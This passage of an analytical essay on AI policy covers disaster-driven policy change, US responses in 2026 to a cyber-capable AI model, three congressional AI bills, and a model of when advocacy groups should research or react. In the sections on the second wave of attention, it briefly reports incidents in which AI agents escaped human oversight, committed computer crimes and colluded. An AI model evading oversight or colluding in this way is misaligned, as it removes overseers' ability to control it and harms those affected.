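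The size of the shock does not explain these results. The 1906 earthquake destroyed much of San Francisco, but it is not on Birkland's list, and the city's promoters responded to it largely with denial. Yet California changed its laws after an earthquake in Mexico. Birkland's main explanation is that a large professional community worked on earthquakes. It began with a scientific society founded in 1906 and later included structural engineers. These experts pressed for a national programme between disasters as well as after them. Witnesses in Congress talked mostly about relief when they discussed a particular earthquake, and about the national programme at other times. Witnesses on hurricanes talked about relief whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane.

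This supports Segerie, although earthquakes and hurricanes also differ in other ways. Earthquakes come without warning, which adds to the dread, and large ones have struck California repeatedly. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, whereas protecting against hurricanes often means unpopular limits on where people may build. Birkland's comparison cannot separate the effect of the experts from these other causes.

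A much broader study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found no general tendency for disasters to improve policy. It used reports in which 85 governments rated their own progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk, and compared the change in these ratings between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of disasters in the earlier period. Most countries reported progress, but those that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual reported slightly less.

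Governments may rate themselves too highly, and eight years is a short period given that the national earthquake programme came 13 years after the Alaska earthquake. The study is good evidence against the idea that a disaster is usually enough by itself, but it did not measure how well prepared each country's experts were, so it cannot show that preparation makes the difference.

### From Claude Mythos to an executive order

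In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. OpenAI soon offered a model with similar abilities to a selected group of companies and agencies.

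By early May the White House was discussing much stronger measures than the Trump administration had previously wanted. According to a Politico article that Encode reprinted, officials were considering an order that would require the government to test and approve a model before a company could release it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that companies might have to prove models safe first, "just like an FDA drug", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

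Opponents of requiring approval before release already had their arguments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the United States usually punishes technology companies after they cause harm, and that approval in advance might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought that testing such a general technology in a laboratory would create a false sense of security. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out that many of the worst risks come from how companies use models internally, and that delaying a release would extend the time when only the company has access. She preferred to give officials early access but no veto over releases.

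Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, with the heads of leading technology companies invited to the ceremony. CSIS says the White House cancelled the signing at the last minute because the president and senior advisers had concerns about the order and technology executives opposed it. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

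The revised order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A leaked earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The order covers only cyber risks, and officials use a classified process to decide which models it applies to. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches.

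The largest concession probably came before 21 May. CSIS compared the final order with the leaked draft and found that the draft was already voluntary, so compulsory approval had been dropped by then. The technology investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI and opposed the order, later called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying releases. He also took credit for the wording that rules out compulsory licensing.

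It is less clear who supplied the ideas. Companies and the Commerce Department had already worked out, under voluntary agreements, how to test models before release, and Anthropic had just given early access to trusted partners through Project Glasswing. The order extended both practices. It looks much more like Toner's suggestion than Hassett's, but early access was a common idea, so the resemblance is weak evidence of her influence. Licensing was not new either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI had openly advocated it for powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023.

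A lack of research may also have limited what the White House could order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* argues that compulsory vetting would have needed test methods that did not exist and would have taken a long time to standardise. Reuel and colleagues had described this gap two years earlier. But the executives and advisers who opposed the order worried about delay and competition with China, so better tests might not have changed their minds.

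Observers also disagreed about how much the order changed. CSIS saw little practical difference, because five leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. Dean Ball thought the order was laying the groundwork for a licensing system and called it a mistake, partly because companies' own researchers would not know which models the classified rules covered. His prediction about licensing has held up fairly well. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

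### What CeSIA saw after Mythos

Segerie was meeting ministers' staff when Anthropic announced Mythos. The news helped him talk about cyberattacks, but most officials didn't look beyond that risk. Many suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, and in every meeting he had to explain that the company was good at marketing and the abilities were somewhat inflated, but the underlying trend was real. He concedes that Mythos, together with a meeting between Anthropic and the White House, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society organisations combined, but he saw no similar change on loss of control. He thinks the main result in the European Union was a push for technological independence from the United States, which left safety even lower on the agenda.

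CeSIA tried to turn the attention into wider concern about AI, but Segerie says it made mistakes and was too slow. He now thinks organisations should have their analysis and relationships in place before an event. He also wants them to make joint public predictions, so that officials have a reason to listen if the predictions come true.

This is one man's account of his own meetings, and CeSIA might have met the same reaction if it had moved faster. Officials may also have understood Mythos correctly. They worried about hacking because Mythos was evidence about hacking, and it gave them little new reason to believe that an AI system would escape human control. An adviser who used it to argue for that would have been asking them to go well beyond the evidence.

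Birkland's earthquake research suggests a further explanation. Cybersecurity already had a large professional community, government agencies and a familiar remedy, which is to find flaws and patch them. The White House could therefore tell the Treasury to coordinate patching. Loss of control has no such remedy, so nobody could have written an equally practical instruction about it.

### A second wave of attention

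Events later in the year provide a partial test, because some did involve loss of control. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition of advocacy groups. The letter cited incidents over the summer in which groups of AI agents had misbehaved, and referred to models that escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. The groups asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, and told senators not to override stronger state laws.

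*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the day before that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) described researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Segerie could not interest French officials in this risk after Mythos, but at least some American politicians were now discussing it.

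This suggests that the content of an event matters a great deal. But Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, also said he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard about the threat to humanity for years. He doubted that everyone in Congress had done the same. This preparation could explain why he would react before others, but he wrote his article after the incidents, so they may also have prompted him to act. The November elections gave politicians another reason to act, since polls showed that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI.

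The administration again chose voluntary measures. In late September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members included Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

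The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its chairs and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord. The companies have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

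### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had been working on a broader law since at least early June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

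On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would require large developers to write risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Progress then slowed. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

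By early December there were three major proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act after releasing an outline in November. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
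|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval in advance | Models must meet government standards |
| Further measures | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Developer liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

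None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. While Trahan was negotiating with Republicans, Encode, ARI and other groups collected more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters asking her not to support a ban on state AI laws. The campaign, the summer's incidents or both may have influenced her. The change may also have lost Obernolte's support, as he has not formally backed the new version.

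None of the proposals has become law. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Companies have also drafted bills. In October Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could close the policy window by making Congress feel it had dealt with the problem. Green-Lowe, by contrast, thinks almost any rule would be better than none. Hashim's warning is plausible, since legislators rarely return quickly to a subject they have just legislated on, but nobody can test the warning because Congress has not passed the bill.

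### Where the provisions came from

Most of what Congress was considering in December existed before Mythos.

| Provision in the 2026 proposals | Earlier versions |
|---|---|
| Developers write safety frameworks | METR's 2023 proposal, company policies, SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |
| Developers report incidents | SB 53 and the California expert report |
| Outsiders check developers | Alstott's 2023 testimony, CAIP's 2024 model bill, SB 1047, Ball's 2025 plan for private certification |
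| Government can block a dangerous model | Alstott's testimony and CAIP's model bill |
| Government can limit how fast capabilities grow | None in a federal bill, according to Hashim and colleagues |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR proposals share the basic structure of CAIP's model bill, with private auditors and a government office that can block a release. CAIP had closed a year earlier, so its staff could not have promoted the bill after Mythos. If the bill's text helped the drafters, it would be a good example of what Friedman called ideas "lying around". But Alstott, Ball and the sponsors of SB 1047 had published similar ideas, so the shared structure alone doesn't show whose work the drafters used.

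According to CSIS, a consensus on safety frameworks is emerging in state and international rules, so the drafters of the FRONTIER Act could adapt requirements that companies already followed. The crisis seems to have mattered more for the provisions that companies had resisted. California removed independent audits from SB 53 in September 2025. A year later, after the politics had changed, six companies agreed to much the same idea in the accord with Trump, and Illinois has passed a law requiring third-party audits from 2027.

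This is a better result for research and early advocacy than Segerie's meetings would suggest. People had prepared usable text on audits, and politicians took it up when they wanted to act. If the three researchers in the opening example had begun their study in January 2026, they would have been about three months into it when Anthropic announced Mythos, and almost finished when companies had four weeks to hire auditors. They could have offered the task force a list of what the auditors should check. But the timing would have been lucky, because nobody could have planned the study around those dates.

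### What would count as lasting change

A new law would be stronger evidence than the accord or the June order. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland describes Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) created in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. Some people credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in 2001, but the Bush administration ended it that year. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because it was the FEMA director's initiative and Congress had not required it. The June order and the task force have the same weakness.

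Laws do not always change behaviour either. In 1988 Congress began funding measures to reduce damage from future disasters, but by mid-1996 the government had spent less than 2% as much on them as on disaster relief. Birkland concluded that officials had written the idea into law but changed little about what they did, because voters reward quick relief more than careful prevention. An AI law could fail in the same way if Congress created a regulator but gave it too few staff to evaluate models.

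Over the next few years, researchers could check whether the auditors report to anyone outside the companies, and whether a company has ever delayed or changed a model because of what an auditor or official found. They would have to compare any such changes with what companies did before April 2026, since some testing would have continued without the crisis. They could also record whether the rules extend beyond cyber risks, and whether Congress funds the regulator in a year when AI is not in the news.

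The SAFE AI Act would be slow to provide such evidence. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the law's provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028, more than two years after Mythos and only months before a presidential election.

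## How time limits and staff size change the choice: a worked model

The three researchers would have needed luck to finish their study just as AI companies started looking for auditors. Without that luck, the value of a long study depends on how many chances to use it remain after it is finished. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose policy windows on an organisation's subject open at random, at an average rate of *L* a year. In each window, an unprepared organisation gets its change adopted with probability *b*, and a prepared one with a higher probability *q*. Preparation takes *T* years, during which the organisation lets every window pass. Decisions on the subject will matter for *H* more years.

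An organisation that only reacts can expect *LHb* successes. One that prepares first has *H* − *T* years left, so it can expect *L*(*H* − *T*)*q*. Preparing is better on average if:

(*H* − *T*)*q* > *Hb*, or equivalently *H* > *Tq*/(*q* − *b*)

If preparation takes 18 months and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5, the break-even point is 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 2.5 years. *q* and *b* affect the break-even point only through their ratio. *H* has to be more than twice *T* if preparation doubles the chance of success, and more than five times *T* if it improves the chance by only a quarter.

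The rate *L* cancels out because frequent windows help both strategies by the same proportion, but it still affects the risk. The table assumes one window every two years on average (*L* = 0.5). This is a guess, since the lobbying study measured how often policy changed, not how often it could have changed.

| Years left (*H*) | Expected successes, reacting | Expected successes, preparing first | Chance that no window opens after preparing |
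|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 78% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 1% |

At the break-even point of 2.5 years, an organisation that prepares first has one year left afterwards and a 61% chance of seeing no window in it. An organisation that reacts throughout has a 29% chance of seeing none. Both have a 22% chance of at least one success, because the prepared organisation's better odds in each window make up for having fewer windows. However, the organisation that prepares is more likely never to get to try, which is hard to explain to donors.

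The calculation also counts every adopted change as good. If a quarter of unprepared successes each did as much harm as each of the others did good, reacting would be worth half as much and the break-even point would fall to about 1.9 years. Ball would probably put the harmful share above a quarter, and Green-Lowe would probably put it below.

### How long decisions will matter

Forecasts of AI progress suggest very different values for *H*. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that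 happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047. With that much time left, an 18-month study is easy to justify.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests a much shorter period. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems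 drive their own development, less than a year away.

Two sources give good reasons to doubt that extrapolation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with company data on real work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI recorded internally and 41 times Google's.

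None of these forecasts gives *H* directly. Governments might settle the most important rules long before AGI, or still be making them long afterwards. An organisation's time limit may be shorter than the time until AGI or until the rules are settled. An organisation with money for two years should not start a study that takes more than about 14 months, given the values of *b* and *q* used above. The year-long study in the opening example would just fit.

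An organisation that cannot choose between the forecasts can average over them. Suppose *H* is equally likely to be one year or ten. Reacting then yields 0.55 expected successes and preparing yields 1.06, even though the study would be useless if *H* is one year. Preparing remains better until the chance of the one-year case reaches about 92%, because ten years contain more windows.

Someone who expects a catastrophe within a year could object that a success in that year would be worth far more than one in a calmer decade. If the two cases are equally likely, reacting becomes the better choice when a success in the one-year case is worth more than about 11 successes in the ten-year case. Green-Lowe might accept that ratio, since he thinks billions of people could die. The choice therefore depends on both how likely the short case is and how much is at stake in it.

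### How quickly research goes out of date

The value of *q* has to allow for studies that turn out to be useless. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* reports several experts' warning that much AI governance research may prove useless, and that its value is hard to judge even afterwards. If half of all studies leave an organisation no better prepared than before, *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and the break-even point rises from 2.5 to 3.5 years.

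A study can also be useful when it appears and lose its value later, and predictions about AI capabilities go out of date especially fast. On 20 April 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began asking experts to predict the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result then was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

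Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar experience. In January she predicted that by December AI would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time, up from about five hours. By 5 March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The tests were nearly too easy for the best models, so the plausible range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR's figure was up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but it was based on a new set of harder tasks. A policy analyst who rewrote a paper in March to reflect the faster trend might have had to rewrite it again.

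The model can include ageing. Suppose the advantage of preparation, *q* − *b*, halves every *h* years if nobody updates the work. Over an unlimited future, that advantage adds up to *L*(*q* − *b*)*h*/ln 2 extra successes, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The organisation gave up *LbT* successes while it prepared. Preparing can therefore pay only if:

*h* > *bT* ln 2/(*q* − *b*)

With the original values, preparing is worse than reacting if *h*, the time the advantage takes to halve, is less than 0.69 years (about eight months), even if decisions matter for a century. If *h* is one year, the break-even point for *H* rises from 2.5 years to 3.2.

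Some parts of most studies go out of date faster than others. Khan's account of who made chipmaking machines was still largely accurate when the export rules came out 21 months later, because competitors need years to build such machines. In the study of developers' reports, a list of current safety tests might be out of date within months, but a method for checking whether a company ran the tests it described should last much longer. Researchers could keep the list in a separate document that one person can revise in a day.

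### Whether AI tools shorten the research

AI tools could reduce *T*, and they already do some research tasks well. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) write that by January 2026 AI could collect data, run analyses and write up results for an academic paper. In November they published a test of whether AI could also decide what to study. They asked 19 AI models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and collected more than 260 usable proposals. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which.

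The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all the models released in 2026 to Snyder's. They usually thought Snyder's questions were more valuable. But the human graders did not agree consistently about the questions, so part of the gap may reflect personal taste.

The results for AI safety research are weaker. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, then tested whether AI models preferred the same proposal in each pair. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. The margin of error for each AI model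 was about ten percentage points, so even the best result was hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The same experiment suggests a way to improve human judgement. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions, but rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only opinions that researchers held strongly after discussion. Two people at a ten-person organisation could score possible studies separately and then talk through their differences in an afternoon.

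Other tests give different results about where the weakness lies. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers researchers later published. The AI models identified the subjects that researchers took up but rarely the concrete approaches, almost the reverse of what Hall and Myers found. One reason may be that *IdeaTaste* mainly rewards proposals for resembling what researchers later did, whereas Hall and Myers asked which design was more convincing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

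Training AI models on expert decisions may help. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management, but that training on journals' publication decisions improved their judgement. To do the same, an AI policy organisation would need a similar archive of good and bad proposals. Records of which bills passed would be a poor substitute, because good bills often fail for reasons unrelated to their merits.

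AI is more useful for sorting policy texts than for judging them. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five aims, including civil rights, national security and safety. A legislator's staff could use it to find which of several hundred bills deal mainly with export controls, but it does not assess whether a policy would work. Carvão and colleagues warn that scores from ordinary chatbots vary with the wording of the request and the model used, and that the value judgements built into these scores are rarely visible.

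Suppose AI makes 40% of the work in an 18-month study four times as fast, while interviews, checking and meetings with officials take as long as before. The study would then take just over a year, and the break-even point for *H* would fall from 2.5 years to 1.75. But the same tools would improve hurried answers. If they raised an unprepared organisation's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3, the break-even point would rise again to about 2.6 years. Faster research is therefore a reason to do more long studies only if AI helps preparation more than it helps hurried answers.

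### Several organisations and reserve staff

A single organisation has to choose when to react and when to prepare, but a field can do both at once. Suppose two organisations have the same *b*, *q* and *T* as before, and their chances of success in a window are independent. If both react, at least one succeeds in 36% of windows. If both prepare, they miss every window for 18 months, and then at least one succeeds in 75%. If one reacts while the other prepares, at least one succeeds in 20% of windows for the first 18 months and 60% after that.

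Splitting the work produces the most successes if *H* is between 2.5 and 3.5 years. Both organisations should react if *H* is shorter and prepare if it is longer. If a second organisation adds nothing because officials need to hear a point only once, splitting is best for any *H* longer than *T*. Segerie thinks officials need to hear the same point from several independent groups, which is closer to the first assumption, that a second organisation does add something.

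Some groups already specialise. Among those 80,000 Hours lists, Epoch AI measures trends, the Institute for Law & AI studies legal questions and the Secure AI Project promotes state and federal rules. Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates gives reason to doubt that the balance between the two is right. Specialising works only if the groups share what they know. A research group that declines to answer a committee's letter should know whom to recommend, and the group that answers should be able to read unfinished research.

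An organisation can also do both kinds of work. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes planned work on risk assessment, AI capabilities and monitoring, alongside urgent, unexpected projects. A ten-person organisation could do something similar by keeping one researcher free for urgent requests. That post would cost about $160,000 a year, based on the Center for AI Policy's minimum budget of $1.6 million for ten staff.

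The reserve researcher would seldom be needed. If a real window opens once every two years and responding takes six person-weeks, that is about 7% of one person's time. Funders would have to let the researcher spend the rest of their time on work that can stop at short notice, such as updating drafts or following bills. Several organisations could share the post, but they would probably all need the researcher in the same week, as they would have after Anthropic announced Mythos.

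### When to accept a request

The basic model exaggerates the conflict because it assumes that an organisation lets every window pass while it prepares. Answering one two-week request every two years would take an average of one week a year. Most of the lost time comes from requests that arrive when no window is open. If an office asks for two weeks of work every month, the researchers lose 24 of their 45 working weeks a year and may never finish the study.

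Answering one request delays the organisation's study by two weeks. This shortens the period in which the organisation can use the study and reduces expected successes by *Lq* × 2/52, or about 0.01. Answering adds 0.2 expected successes if the window is real, meaning that the committee will make a decision the organisation could influence. The organisation should therefore accept if the chance of a real window is more than about 5%. If the request leads to five more of the same size, the researchers lose twelve weeks and the chance has to be above 29%. Time spent returning to interrupted work raises both thresholds.

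Answering a request may also improve the study. Wohlstetter's work on nuclear strategy, for example, grew out of a practical question from the Air Force. If five years remain, a request that raises *q* by just over half a percentage point makes up for the two-week delay even if the bill fails. A conversation with committee staff could easily do that by showing the researchers that officials lack the legal power to demand the records the study relies on. AI tools are unlikely to supply this kind of knowledge if they are weak at choosing questions.

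The benefit shrinks with repetition, because researchers learn little from a fourth call about the same clause. Officials also ask about problems they already recognise. After Mythos, an organisation that chose its subjects from their requests would have worked almost entirely on cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours argues that researchers have to start work on policies before anyone knows exactly what the risks will be, which means keeping some studies that no official has requested.

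The table gives a rule for each input. The percentages depend on the invented values above, so an organisation should replace those values with its own estimates.

| Input | Accept the request if | Decline it or pass it on if |
|---|---|---|
| *L*, how often windows open | There is a date, a committed sponsor and a text to amend, so the chance of a real decision is above 5% for two weeks' work or 29% for twelve | The office wants general background and has no decision to make |
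| *b*, the chance of success unprepared | Staff can already offer wording or a fact they would defend in public | They would repeat what a better-informed group is sending |
| *T*, the time preparation takes | Staff can finish within a limit agreed beforehand | The delay would push the study past a scheduled decision |
| *q*, the chance of success prepared | Officials will answer questions or test part of the study | Earlier requests have already taught researchers the same thing |
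| *H*, how long decisions matter | The rule would be hard to change later, or the organisation may close before the study ends | Officials will revise the rule soon after the study is due |

By these rules, the ten-person organisation should answer the letter it receives in June. The committee has a bill and a deadline, and the researchers can already say which reporting duties a regulator could check. They should still finish the study, because the remaining six months of work are worth doing if decisions will matter for at least ten more months. They could offer the committee two weeks of work and one follow-up call, and agree to do more only if it schedules a vote.
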